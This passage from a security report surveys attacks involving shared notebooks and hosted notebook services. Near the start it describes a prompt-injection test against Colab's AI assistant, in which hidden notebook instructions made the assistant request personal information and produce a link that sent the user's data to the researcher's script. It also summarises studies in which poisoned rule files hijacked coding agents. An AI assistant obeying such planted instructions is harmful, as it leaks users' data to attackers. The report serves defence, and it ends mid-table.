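At that time the victim had to paste the attacker's text into the chat, so the danger was small. The researcher reported the problem anyway, expecting Google to start giving the assistant the notebook's contents. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw, and closed the report in January 2024 without paying a reward. Later that year, Colab began to include notebook content in the assistant's prompt.

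The researcher then tested a notebook with hidden instructions. The assistant talked like a pirate, asked the user for personal information and produced a link. When the researcher clicked the link, it sent the name and e-mail address from the chat, along with the notebook's source code, to a script the researcher controlled. Colab normally shows a confirmation page before it opens an outside link, but it made an exception for Google's own domains. No confirmation page appeared because the script ran on Apps Script, a Google service where users can host their own programs. Saved cell outputs were not part of the prompt, so the attack could not expose them.

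This attack can begin before the victim runs any cells. Asking the assistant to explain a stranger's notebook is sensible, but it may let the notebook's author influence the answer. The user still has to believe the assistant and click the link, and a pirate asking for an e-mail address is not very convincing. The researcher chose the pirate to make the manipulation obvious, and a real attacker would presumably want the assistant to sound normal. Like Piazza's exercise, the test did not measure how many users would be deceived.

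In July 2025 Google gave all users a much more capable version of the assistant, which can carry out tasks with several steps. Google says this agent corrects errors and adjusts its plan as it works, so its final actions may differ from the plan the user approved. By default the agent has no access to Drive files or Secrets, but it can write code that uses them if the user explicitly asks. Since August 2025 users have also been able to turn off AI features for individual notebooks, a change that teachers requested.

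A newer feature gives notebook authors an official way to influence the assistant. *Introducing Learn Mode* (Shumway and LaPresta, 2026) announced Custom Instructions for Colab in April. For example, an author can tell the assistant to act as a tutor or to prefer a particular library. Colab stores these instructions in the notebook and applies them to future conversations in it, even when someone else opens a shared copy. This is helpful for a class, but a malicious author could try to use it to make the assistant recommend a harmful package. The announcement does not describe any check for hostile instructions. Users who know about the instructions can switch them on and off from the chat box.

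Tests of other coding assistants suggest this concern is realistic. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports experiments on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which write code and can run commands on a developer's computer. The researchers put hostile instructions in coding rule files, which developers share to tell an assistant how to work on a project. They prepared 314 attacks, and the success rate reached 84% in the most vulnerable case.

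*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests in which researchers loaded a poisoned rule file into one of five real software projects, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it ran. The attacks worked with several programming languages and with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a command failed, an assistant could work out the error and try another way.

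Custom Instructions resemble these rule files, since both give an assistant instructions and travel with shared work. But the 84% figure can't be applied to Colab, because the researchers tested other products with models that have since been surpassed, and Colab's agent asks for approval of its plan. The figure also measures how often software followed a hostile file that was already in place, not how likely a developer was to obtain one.

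Google does not regard prompt injection as a problem one can "solve" and move on from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Gavish is discussing Google's office software, but his reason also applies to Colab: assistants increasingly act on their own while working with material from many sources.

### How much the hosted machine protects

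A defender of Colab could argue that these tests exaggerate the danger, because a stranger's code runs on Google's machine, not the user's laptop. Google promotes this advantage. In *Announcing the Colab MCP Server*, Mew (2026) introduces a tool that connects AI agents to Colab, which he presents as a secure "sandbox", an isolated place to run code. He suggests that running an agent's code directly on one's own hardware may not be ideal.

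The reply is largely right for someone who connects nothing to Colab, because a fresh Colab machine has none of the personal files and keys stored on a laptop. Colab is clearly the safer choice for an unfamiliar tutorial.

That condition is hard to keep, because many useful notebooks need private data or keys. HiddenLayer describes a similar attack on Amazon SageMaker, another hosted service, in which a malicious notebook or model could copy all the data in the connected storage. Hive Security recommends testing strangers' notebooks from a separate Google account with an empty Drive and no keys. This would make Piazza's attack nearly worthless, because the account would hold no files or keys to steal even if the victim accepted the dialog. A separate account is less practical for someone who wants to train a model on real data.

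Colab's isolation also stops protecting users once they download the results. Help Net Security's *Google Colab CLI opens runtimes to Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports on a command-line tool that lets people and AI agents run code on Colab and download files to their own computers. In Google's demonstration, an agent fine-tunes a small language model on Colab, downloads the resulting files and shuts down the machine. Hostile training code could have planted a backdoor in the model, and deleting the machine would not have removed it. A downloaded pickle file could also run code when the user loads it on their own computer. The hosted machine doesn't help either when a Colab page merely directs visitors to a harmful download, as Help Net Security's *Fake Gemini installer delivers Vidar infostealer via Google Colab lure* (2026) describes.

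The host can also have flaws. On 13 July 2026, Google Cloud disclosed a missing permission check in the code repositories of Colab Enterprise and two other Google products. It warned in its *Colab Enterprise release notes* that a logged-in attacker could have taken over another customer's repository. A notebook from a company's own repository could therefore, in principle, have come from an outsider. Google Cloud reported no attacks in the notice, which concerns the company version of Colab, not the free service that Piazza used.

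## Software flaws that let a notebook act when it is opened

Jupyter's developers designed it to let users safely read a stranger's notebook before running it. In 2025 and 2026, however, researchers reported flaws in several notebook programs that could harm someone who had only opened a file, clicked something in it or converted it to another format.

### Why Jupyter filters a stranger's saved outputs

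A notebook's saved outputs can include JavaScript, for example to display interactive charts. This JavaScript runs inside Jupyter's own web page, which can make the server run code, so a hostile script could run code on the server without the user running a cell. This is a form of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside a page that the victim trusts.

To prevent a notebook from acting when it is opened, Jupyter checks whether each output came from code that the current user ran. If so, Jupyter displays the output in full. If the output arrived with the file, Jupyter removes any scripts and other risky parts before displaying it. Text cells always go through this filter, even in the user's own notebooks.

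Jupyter also needs to remember which notebooks the user has already run:

1. When the user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature, a short code that depends on the file's contents and a secret key.
2. It stores the signature in a database that only this user can change.
3. When the user opens a notebook, the server computes the signature again and looks for it in the database.
4. If it finds a match, Jupyter displays the saved outputs in full. Otherwise it filters them.

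An attacker can't send a valid signature along with a notebook, because the signatures are in the victim's own database.

Running one cell doesn't make the whole notebook trusted. Jupyter stores a signature only if the user has rerun or cleared every output that came from somebody else, or has chosen "Trust Notebook" from a menu. The menu option signs the file as it is, which is useful when rerunning the code would take hours, but it also lets users trust a notebook that nobody has checked.

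Jupyter's trust mechanism is awkward for teams because each colleague has a different key, so a shared notebook always arrives untrusted. Jupyter suggests rerunning the notebook, trusting it by hand or sharing one signature database. With a shared database, one colleague who ran a hostile notebook could make its outputs trusted for the whole team.

The filter has to remove everything dangerous while keeping harmless web content, such as tables and links. Several of the flaws below exist because the filter's designers overlooked a feature or wrongly considered it harmless.

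### Opening a notebook

marimo is a notebook program that stores its notebooks as ordinary Python files. According to marimo's *Security*, opening a notebook for editing doesn't execute its code, and no user code should run without an explicit action by the user.

CVE Program's *CVE-2026-75149* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a way around this rule. A marimo notebook can contain settings as well as code. One setting specified a command for starting an MCP server, a program that gives an AI assistant access to outside tools. An attacker could put any command there. When the victim opened the notebook for editing, marimo ran the command on the victim's computer before any cell had run, so even opening the file in marimo to check its cells triggered the attack.

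marimo's developers knew that notebooks could come from strangers, and the program already removed some settings from them. Before version 0.23.15, it didn't remove this one. GajShield, a security company, reports that the fix keeps only settings on an approved list and discards those that control AI services, MCP servers and secrets. This is safer than blocking particular commands, because developers don't have to predict what an attacker will try. marimo released the fix on 23 July 2026, nearly four weeks before the CVE entry appeared.

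VulnCheck's *marimo &lt; 0.23.15 API Key Exfiltration via Malicious Notebook PEP-723 Metadata* describes a related flaw that the same release fixed. A notebook could change the address to which marimo sent AI requests. Marimo could then send the victim's OpenAI key to the attacker, but only if the victim used the AI assistant. The victim didn't have to run a cell.

For unfamiliar notebooks, marimo also has an --untrusted option, which opens the file in a container, an isolated environment on the user's computer. For a local notebook, the container receives only a temporary copy.

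An earlier case involved Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, which can display notebooks. VS Code opens unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode, which is meant to stop their contents from running code. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* describes a flaw in versions up to 1.89.1, which a researcher at the security firm found in April 2024. The victim had to open the attacker's folder and then a notebook in it. A script hidden in a saved error message could then run, because VS Code didn't properly filter such messages in one optional display mode. The attacker could turn this mode on with a settings file in the same folder. The script could read and write files on the victim's computer and use that access to run code.

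STAR Labs considers the flaw highly severe, but Microsoft disagreed, replying in August 2024 that running code was "no longer possible" unless the user accepted a prompt to save a file in a location the attacker controlled. This wording suggests that a change to VS Code had already blocked the easiest version of the attack. STAR Labs published its account in May 2025 without naming a version that fixes the flaw.

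JupyterLab, Jupyter's main interface, has had similar problems. Ecosyste.ms' *GHSA-4952-p58q-6crx* records a 2021 flaw that let an untrusted notebook run code as soon as it loaded. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1481* (2026) describes a 2024 flaw that attackers could exploit through a notebook's text cells. Opening such a notebook could give the attacker access to all the data the victim could reach. JupyterLab's developers fixed both flaws.

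### Clicking a button or a link

JupyterLab lets authors put buttons in a notebook that carry out JupyterLab commands, such as running cells. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2681* (2026) explains how an attacker could misuse these buttons through a flaw, CVE-2026-42557. The filter for saved outputs left the buttons in notebooks from strangers, and JupyterLab carried out their commands without checking whether the buttons belonged to its own interface. An attacker could therefore share a notebook with a button in its saved output that looked like an ordinary control. The button appeared as soon as the victim opened the notebook.

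One click could run the attacker's code or delete files. The victim would see the code running and might be able to stop it, but might not notice the deletions for some time. With several clicks in the right order and access to the victim's clipboard, the attacker could also control a terminal, where commands may have more access than notebook code does. This attack worked only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Google Chrome.

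Users of the affected versions could protect themselves only by updating or by not clicking. The update also lets administrators disable the buttons.

People who get JupyterLab as part of a larger product have to wait for that product's maker to pass on the fix. The CVE Program's record *CVE-2026-42557* (2026) dates from 13 May 2026. By 28 August it also listed Red Hat's updates for OpenShift AI, a platform whose ready-made notebook environments contained the flaw.

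A related flaw, CVE-2026-40171, let an attacker steal the victim's access token. A Jupyter server creates a random token when it starts, and anyone who has this token can use the server. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2682* (2026), the victim again had to open a hostile notebook and click something that looked legitimate. With the token, the attacker could read and change files, run code and open terminals. Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, reported the flaw. Users who couldn't update could disable two help extensions instead.

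An attacker who has a Jupyter server's token could use it even if the server is on a laptop that outsiders can't reach. *More than just data*, Nizry's post for the security company Sonar, explains that a Jupyter server by default accepts requests from other websites if they include the token. A hostile page in the victim's own browser could therefore pass on the attacker's commands.

Nizry used this behaviour in an attack on JupyterLab Desktop, a version of JupyterLab that runs as an ordinary application. Installing it makes it the default program for opening notebook files. It normally opened links from a notebook in a separate window, but links inside mathematical formulas lacked this protection. If the victim clicked one of these links, the attacker's website replaced the notebook in the same window. The website could then get the address of the victim's Jupyter server from the application,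 and this address included the token. The attacker could then use the token to upload a new notebook, mark it as trusted and run its code.

Jupyter's developers fixed the handling of these links in JupyterLab in August 2025, eight days after Sonar reported the problem. A second flaw in JupyterLab Desktop let an attacker run commands if the victim connected the application to a server address the attacker supplied. The developers did not fix it and announced that the application would receive no more security updates. Nizry advises JupyterLab Desktop users to switch to other software.

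Nizry also found a flaw that an attacker could exploit without a malicious notebook. It affected the Jupyter plugin for JetBrains programming tools, including PyCharm, which comes with the plugin. In the worst case, if a victim had any notebook open in one of these tools and visited the attacker's website, the attacker could run code on the victim's computer. For this demonstration, Nizry had also installed a plugin for the Stream Deck, a small control panel with programmable buttons. Without that plugin, the harm would depend on what else the victim had installed. Sonar reported the flaw in August 2025, and JetBrains released a fix five months later.

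### Converting a notebook

People often use nbconvert to convert notebooks to web pages or other documents. By default, it doesn't run the notebook's code. Hack The Box's *The Notebook You Trust Could Be Reading Your Secrets* (2026) describes two flaws that a security tester found while examining a system that converted notebooks automatically.

The first, CVE-2026-39378, let a notebook copy private files into the web page that nbconvert made from it. nbconvert has an option to put images inside the page instead of linking to them. With this option on, it read any file that a text cell named as an image, without checking that the file was in the notebook's own folder. If an attacker named a file containing passwords, the page would contain the file's contents in encoded form. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-39378* (2026) notes that the option is off by default.

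This attack works only if the attacker can see the finished page. Someone who converts a stranger's notebook on a laptop loses nothing unless they publish the result or send it back. A service that converts notebooks from the public and displays the results is in more danger, because an attacker can submit a notebook and view the page. A university system that converts students' homework, for example, could expose its own files to a student.

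The second flaw, CVE-2026-39377, involved attachments, which are files stored inside a notebook. When nbconvert exported a notebook to Markdown, a simple text format, it saved the attachments under names the notebook's author had chosen. A crafted name could make nbconvert save a file outside the intended folder. On a badly configured web server, an attacker might place a file where the server would later run it.

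In both cases, nbconvert could reach only the files its user account could access. Hack The Box therefore recommends running conversions in an isolated environment with few permissions. The tester reported the flaws on 15 January 2026, and Jupyter released a fix on 8 April.

### Running a notebook

An attacker doesn't need any of these flaws if the victim runs the notebook, but users may not always realise that they are running code. In marimo, edit mode waits for the user to run a cell, but run mode turns the notebook into a web application and treats its contents as trusted. Someone who opens a stranger's notebook in run mode just to look at it loses the protection of edit mode.

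The table lists the recent flaws and the VS Code case, with the versions that contain them.

| Program and flaw | Victim's action | Attacker's gain | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marimo, CVE-2026-75149 | Opens a notebook for editing | Runs a command on the victim's computer | Before 0.23.15 | 0.23.15 |
| VS Code, STAR Labs' finding | Opens a folder and a notebook in it | Reads and writes files, runs code | Up to 1.89.1 | STAR Labs names no fixed version |
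| JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook, CVE-2026-42557 | Clicks a deceptive button | Runs code, deletes files | JupyterLab before 4.5.7; Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 | JupyterLab 4.5.7; Notebook 7.5.6 |
| JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebook, CVE-2026-40171 | Clicks a deceptive control | Steals the token and takes over the session | JupyterLab up to 4.5.6; Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 | JupyterLab 4.5.7; Notebook 7.5.6 |
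| JupyterLab Desktop, CVE-2025-59842 | Clicks a link in a formula | Steals the token, runs code | Nizry names no versions | Fixed in JupyterLab; Desktop no longer receives security updates |
| JupyterLab Desktop, second flaw | Connects to the attacker's server address | Runs commands | Nizry names no versions | None |
| JetBrains Jupyter plugin, CVE-2026-25847 | Visits a website with a notebook open | At worst, runs code | PyCharm before 2025.3.2 | PyCharm 2025.3.2 |
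| nbconvert, CVE-2026-39378 | Converts to a web page with images embedded | Sees private files in the result | 6.5 to 7.17.0 | 7.17.1 |
| nbconvert, CVE-2026-39377 | Exports to Markdown | Writes files outside the intended folder | 6.5 to 7.17.0 | 7.17.1 |

### Security fixes across the Jupyter projects

Hostile files are only one of the dangers Jupyter's developers face. In 2025, *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* examined how often different kinds of weakness appear in security-related changes to Jupyter's code. The researchers collected all 40,962 changes from 156 repositories belonging to three groups that develop Jupyter software. They searched the descriptions for words related to security, which narrowed the set to 400. A language model then matched 323 of these to a standard list of dangerous weaknesses. The researchers removed automated entries and checked the rest by hand, which left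 62.

| Type of weakness | Changes |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate protection | 19 |
| Poor control over who can do what | 17 |
| Mishandling of files, memory or other resources | 12 |
| Failure to follow coding standards | 8 |
| Failure to make harmful input or output safe | 4 |
| Poor control over the order of operations | 1 |
| Poor handling of errors and unusual conditions | 1 |

Fourteen of the 19 changes in the first row concerned cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send commands to a server where the visitor is logged in. The deceptive button and the token theft would belong to the fifth row, where the researchers put cross-site scripting. Only four of the 62 changes were of this type. Jupyter's developers seem to have put more security work into controlling access to servers than into making shared files safe to open.

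These numbers are rough. Developers sometimes describe a security fix vaguely so that attackers won't notice it, and a search for security words would miss such a fix. The 62 changes also include some that relaxed security, such as one that turned off warnings about unencrypted connections for single-user servers because encryption can be hard to set up. The study doesn't cover fixes to marimo, VS Code or JetBrains' tools.

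The researchers found no security problems in notebook documents themselves, but they were looking for ordinary programming mistakes in popular projects. A search for malicious notebooks would have needed a different sample and different methods.

### Why the number of flaws doesn't measure attacks

The same study collected 60 CVE reports about Jupyter software from 2015 to 2024, and found that the number of reports in a US government database doubled between 2023 and 2024. This doesn't show that attacks doubled, because a CVE report shows only that someone found and registered a flaw.

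The number of reported flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1707* (2026) describes a 2024 JupyterLab flaw that was reported through a bug bounty programme paid for by the European Commission. Jupyter currently offers no bounties. If fewer people look for flaws as a result, reports could fall even though the software is no safer.

The count of CVE numbers also depends on what developers choose to register. marimo publishes formal advisories for flaws that directly affect users or long-running applications, but it mentions general safety improvements only in its release notes. Nizry gives no CVE number for the JupyterLab Desktop flaw that remains unfixed, so the count could leave it out.

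Databases can also list one flaw several times. OSV has separate entries for the deceptive button in Jupyter Notebook and in JupyterLab, and the JupyterLab entry is OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2537* (2026). The token theft flaw appears in OSV's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* (2026), dated 30 April 2026, in CVE Program's *CVE-2026-40171* (2026), dated 6 May, and in OSV's Python entry, dated 13 July. The 2024 flaw involving text cells has a Python entry with a 2026 number. Anyone who counted the entries from July 2026 as new flaws would be counting mostly old ones.

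Severity scores estimate how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow, but they don't measure actual attacks. The deceptive-button flaw scores 9.6 out of 10 in OSV's entry and 8.8 in Red Hat's assessment, although both use the same version of the scoring system.

No published account of these flaws reports an attack through a shared notebook. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of the deceptive button, the token theft or the nbconvert flaw that exposes files. But it assessed each flaw within about a day of the flaw's publication, when attackers had had little time to use the details. Later checks are more informative. HOL's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026), from a website that tracks software flaws, did not list the deceptive button as exploited on 27 November. HOL's *marimo &lt; 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration*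 (2026) did not list marimo's opening flaw as exploited on 17 November.

By contrast, GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) confirms that attackers exploited another marimo flaw, but that one involved servers exposed to the internet and didn't need a shared file.

Attacks through shared files could still have happened without anyone reporting them, since a victim whose passwords were stolen after opening a notebook might never connect the two events. Such attacks may also be rare simply because many people run strangers' notebooks anyway, so an attacker can usually put the payload in a cell. The flaws matter most to people who would open a notebook but not run it, and to services that convert files submitted by the public.

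## Reported attacks involving notebook services

Criminals do use notebook services, and news reports tend to call all the results "notebook" attacks. The reports cover three quite different things:

- **Hostile notebooks** contain code that harms the person who runs them.
- **Bait pages** are notebooks that persuade readers to download ordinary malware from somewhere else.
- **Open servers** are notebook servers that outsiders can reach over the internet, so an attacker can run code on them directly.

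The threat models and the staged Colab attack in MITRE's catalogue involve hostile notebooks, but no confirmed real case of one has turned up. Most of the alarming headlines are about open servers instead. Part of the confusion comes from the name, because "a Jupyter Notebook" can mean a running copy of the Jupyter web application, as Matt Muir of the company Cado Security explains in Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*. The attackers in that article broke into servers and didn't send anyone an .ipynb file.

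### Casino spam on Colab

In 2023 the website security company Sucuri examined a small piece of malicious code on a hacked website. The code downloaded a list of links, picked 900 at random and added them to a page, where spammers usually add five or ten. All 141,341 links on the list led to Colab notebooks written in Russian, which contained links to online casinos.

These notebooks contained text, pictures and links but no Python code. The spammers used Colab as a free web host with a respectable address. Links from hacked websites, and from one notebook to another, helped search engines find the pages. Some notebooks also offered a download, probably of a gambling application, but clicking it only led to a Google error message.

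To estimate how many Google accounts the spammers had, Sucuri's researchers opened random links and noted who owned each notebook. They stopped when the same owners kept coming up, after finding just over 100 accounts, an average of a thousand or more notebooks per account. Using many accounts kept each one within Google's free storage limits, and if Google closed one, the spammers lost only a small part of their pages. The owners' names belonged to real people, mostly in Africa and Asia. Sucuri thinks the spammers most likely hacked these people's accounts, but they may have created fake accounts under copied names.

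The casino campaign was about a year old when Sucuri found it. Google listed about 100,000 Colab pages containing the word "casino". A search for phrases from another scam, which promises free books and then signs people up for expensive subscriptions, gave 2.61 million results on Colab. Google's result counts are rough estimates, so these figures only indicate the scale of the spam. Sucuri has no figures for how many people opened the pages or lost money.

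### Colab pages that led to malware

By 2025 criminals were using similar pages to spread malware. Analysts at the IT management software company ManageEngine noticed a cluster of Colab notebooks in search results for popular programs. The notebooks came from different accounts but had identical installation guides, which the attackers had written with a language model. According to ManageEngine's *QRSwapper analysis*, the download link led to a fake Reddit page, which gave the reader another link and a password. That link led to a fake file-sharing site, where the reader downloaded a ZIP file containing malware.

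ManageEngine named one of the programs in this campaign QRSwapper. It installs a browser extension disguised as Google Translate, which checks the current web page for QR codes every three seconds. If a code contains a cryptocurrency address, the extension swaps it for a code with the attacker's address, so payments made by scanning it go to the attacker. QRSwapper also searches the victim's documents for passwords and keys. If the victim uses the Coinbase wallet extension, QRSwapper can replace it with a fake one that asks for the wallet's password.

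ManageEngine estimates that 60 victims lost $29,271.60, but it counted each payment into six of the attackers' wallets between July and early October 2025 as a separate victim, and one person could have made several payments. Two payments, of $9,698 and $7,965, account for about 60% of the money, while seven payments in another currency total $3.07. The real loss could be higher, because the attackers regularly changed wallets and the total excludes anything they took with stolen passwords. ManageEngine also found over 50 people on help forums with browser problems that suggested QRSwapper, and some of them may be among the 60. It is unclear how many people in either group had come through Colab.

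A case from July 2026 has much better evidence about a single victim. Someone at an organisation in Europe, the Middle East or Africa ran what looked like a Windows installer for Google's Gemini assistant but was Vidar, a well-known infostealer. *When AI Becomes the Lure* (Ramanathan, 2026) describes the investigation by the security company Darktrace, whose analysts searched the web for the file's name. The top result was a Colab page with a download prompt, which led to a separate website called "Windows Software Hub" that offered the fake installer.

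Ramanathan describes the installer as hosted on Colab, but the investigation suggests that the file came from the second website. Darktrace had no record of the download, so the Colab page's role in this infection is an inference, though a fairly strong one because the victim's computer had connected to Colab immediately before the program ran. Darktrace's software isolated the computer, but Microsoft's security software later reported activity consistent with the theft of browser passwords. The Colab page was still online on 15 July, so there may well have been other victims.

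Four months later, researchers at the security company Cynet found a Colab notebook that offered a Windows version of Grand Theft Auto VI, which had no PC version. Help Net Security's *Fake GTA 6 download goes after Steam logins and crypto wallet data* (2026) reports that the link led to a page also called "Windows Software Hub", with a "Virus Free" badge. The page advertised a 72 MB download, but the archive held a program of less than 1 MB, which carried an infostealer called WARDEN. In both this case and the Gemini case, the archive included a README file with instructions to run the program as administrator and exempt it from antivirus checks. The same people may have run both attacks, or two groups may have bought the same kit.

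| Campaign | Colab pages | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Casino spam, 2022–2023 | 141,341 links | No count |
| QRSwapper, 2025 | A cluster, no count | 60 payments worth $29,271.60, and over 50 possible infections |
| Fake Gemini installer, July 2026 | One identified | One known |
| Fake Grand Theft Auto VI, November 2026 | One identified | No count |

None of these victims had to run a cell. They were looking for an AI assistant, a game or some other popular program, and many had probably never used a notebook. The malware ran on their own Windows computers, not on Colab. These campaigns are good evidence that criminals can publish on Colab and attract readers there, but they provide almost no evidence about how dangerous it is to run a stranger's notebook.

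### Why a Google address helps

ManageEngine suspects that Colab pages do well in search results and that browsers and security tools are less likely to flag them. Sucuri's searches partly support this, since keywords from the casino notebooks' titles brought up Colab links on the first page of Google's results. But hacked websites also linked to those notebooks, so the Colab address may only partly explain their ranking.

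A familiar address can also reassure the reader. Ramanathan argues this about the fake Gemini installer, and it seems especially plausible there because Gemini is a Google product and the page was on a Google site. Nobody has tested how many people would have refused the same download from an unknown site.

Companies are also reluctant to block Google. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, investigated thieves who kept their malicious code in a public Google spreadsheet. Cisco's Jan Heijdra says in IT-Online's *Crypto theft operation being run out of a public Google spreadsheet* (2026) that "almost every organisation on earth allows traffic to Google Docs". A company that checks its network logs would see only a request for a document. Colab probably gives attackers somewhat less protection, because many companies could block it without disrupting anyone's work.

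Google pages are free and easy to replace. The spreadsheet went offline after Talos reported it in April 2026, but about a week later the thieves were running the campaign from a new one. *Abuse of Google Groups by the Lumma Stealer and Ninja Browser malware* cites a count of more than 4,000 malicious Google Groups and 3,500 Google-hosted web addresses in another campaign. Criminals use other trusted hosts in the same way. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports 3,501 fake pages on Hugging Face.

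The Google address helps the attackers less once the victim starts the download. In the reported Colab malware campaigns, the file appears to have come from a website outside Google, and the victim's browser or antivirus software could still have blocked it. This is presumably why the attackers included instructions for getting past the antivirus.

### Servers open to the internet

Recent versions of Jupyter require an access token by default, but some organisations remove this protection and leave the server reachable from the internet. Anyone who finds the server can run code on it from a web browser.

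Security companies study these attacks with honeypots, systems they deliberately expose to record what intruders do. Aqua Security set up a Jupyter honeypot that imitated a company's server, with real notebooks and data files for an attacker to damage. Aqua's *Threat Alert* describes an intruder who downloaded some tools, pasted in a ransomware script by hand and ran it. The script encrypts every file in a chosen location and then deletes itself. The attack stopped early, so Aqua's researchers ran the script in their laboratory. The attacker left no ransom note, perhaps because this was a trial run or because the honeypot shut down too soon.

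Aqua also searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and found about 200 Jupyter servers that required no login at the time. Some of these may have been honeypots too. The search did not show how many of the servers had been attacked.

Cado Security, now part of Darktrace, recorded two attacks aimed at mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In the earlier attack, the intruder opened Jupyter's built-in terminal and ran a script that installed a mining program, shut down any rival miners and hid its own activity. The script also stole credentials for cloud services and tried to spread to related machines. Help Net Security reports that the attacker soon tried to use the stolen credentials. Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn* confirms that Cado observed this attack in a honeypot.

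*Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes the later attack, which was also recorded by a honeypot. The attackers' commands tried to install a Windows program and, if that failed, a Linux version. Both could mine several cryptocurrencies. Gould found that the same attackers had also prepared a version for web servers running PHP, a common programming language for websites. They seem to have been targeting any poorly protected server, whether or not it ran notebooks.

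CSA Singapore's *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) warned of attackers who used open notebook servers to flood other computers with traffic. Fixed Intel, which reposted findings by the security company Sysdig, reports that one of the attackers who exploited marimo's server flaw used stolen credentials to copy data from a Redis database server.

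In these attacks, the attacker connects directly to the server, so nobody has to share a file or persuade a user to open or trust one. They are therefore not supply-chain attacks, and they need different defences. A login requirement and a firewall keep intruders off a server, but they don't protect a legitimate user who logs in and runs a hostile notebook. Likewise, checking strangers' notebooks before running them doesn't protect a server that anyone can enter.

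An intruder could combine the two kinds of attack by adding harmful code to notebooks on an open server and waiting for the owner's colleagues to run them. Neither Aqua nor Cado describes anyone doing this. The intruders they recorded already had control of the machine and used it straight away.

### The search for a confirmed malicious notebook

A search in December 2026 found no confirmed attacks using notebooks on Colab, Kaggle or GitHub, or in fake job tests. An attack counted as confirmed if a notebook's author deliberately included harmful code and that code harmed a real person who ran it. The search consisted of five web queries (one each for Kaggle, GitHub and Colab, and two for job tests), two news queries about Colab and one query on the research archive arXiv. It was short and left out malware databases and news about Kaggle and Jupyter, so it could easily have missed a case.

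Several reported attacks targeted people who might well use notebooks, though none of the accounts mentions a notebook. A group called Banana Squad published 67 GitHub repositories that imitated harmless projects but contained malicious Python files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Banana Squad’s Stealthy GitHub Malware Campaign Targets Devs*. ThaiCERT's *Warning to Developers* (2025) describes Python repositories aimed at developers and data analysts, some of which posed as GPT tools. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* describes an extension for the image-generation program ComfyUI that apparently stole users' login details. A group that objects to AI art had published the extension.

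The reported fake job tests used ordinary code projects rather than notebooks. Such tests still seem an ideal way to deliver a malicious notebook, because an applicant for a data science job would expect to receive a notebook and run it. In May 2026 someone calling himself Maxwell advertised work in a Slack chat group run by the software company Elastic, and privately sent interested developers a test project for an online shop. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Contagious Interview malware in SVG images*, the project worked normally but also stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets. Wilhoit analyses a Python test, supposedly for a job at the bank Capital One, that arrived as a ZIP file with malicious code in a clipboard module.

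The closest case involving Kaggle is a package called kaggle-runner. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3693*, one of its advertised functions opened a reverse shell to the package's author, either from the user's own computer or from a notebook session on Kaggle. The documentation didn't mention the shell. The author had left one of their own passwords in the code with a joking comment, so the package could be a careless personal tool rather than a trap. OSV lists it as malicious, but the entry doesn't identify anyone who was harmed.

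Hive Security calls the theft of keys from Colab sessions "the most common attack", but its article only explains how such a theft would work. It names no victims and gives no count of thefts.

Hostile notebooks may really be rare, at least on hosted services. The fake job tests stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which are on the applicant's own computer and not on a fresh Colab machine. Similarly, the people behind the bait pages already had readers on Colab but sent them elsewhere to download a Windows program. A hostile notebook would better suit a thief who wanted a private dataset, a trained model or a key for a paid AI service.

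### Why such a case could go unreported

Evidence from a hosted session disappears quickly. Darktrace could reconstruct the Gemini case because its software monitored the victim's network and Microsoft's monitored the computer. If a notebook steals a key on Colab, the theft happens on Google's machine, where the victim's employer normally has no security software. The employer's network logs would show little more than a connection to Google. Colab later deletes the machine, and the victim may have run dozens of other notebooks before anyone misuses the key. The notebook file may still be in the victim's Drive, but it won't contain the harmful code if it downloaded that code from elsewhere.

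Private sharing makes discovery depend partly on luck. Maxwell moved his conversations into direct messages, where other members of the group couldn't see the project. Elastic's researchers learned of it because he had chosen their company's chat group and someone alerted them. When they wrote their report, no antivirus product detected the malicious projects they had collected. Search engines and researchers who collect public notebooks won't find a malicious notebook that someone shares with one person by e-mail or through Drive.

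A large public campaign would be harder to miss. Sucuri found more than 141,000 spam notebooks by starting from one hacked website, and ManageEngine's analysts came across bait pages in ordinary search results. Any hostile notebooks that have escaped notice are therefore more likely to be few or privately shared.

There is also no central register of malicious notebooks comparable to the public list of malicious packages that the Open Source Security Foundation maintains and OSV republishes. OSV's *MAL-2025-38654* (2025) records an npm package named vscode-notebook-renderer, which ran an infostealer during installation. The entry gives the package's name, the date and a short description, so people can check whether they installed it and researchers can count such packages. CVE entries can't serve this purpose for notebooks because they cover only software flaws. Someone who discovers a malicious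 notebook can report it to the host and write about it, as ManageEngine did with the bait pages it found. Google began removing the malicious links, but ManageEngine's account doesn't list the notebooks that contained them.

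## Reported attacks through shared models

Researchers have found several groups of models uploaded to Hugging Face to harm the people who used them. Malicious models are therefore much better documented than malicious notebooks, but there is still little evidence about victims. Of the six cases in the table, only the fake Qwen2 models left public signs that a payload had run on strangers' machines.

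| Case | Reported | What started the payload | What the payload did |
|---|---|---|---|
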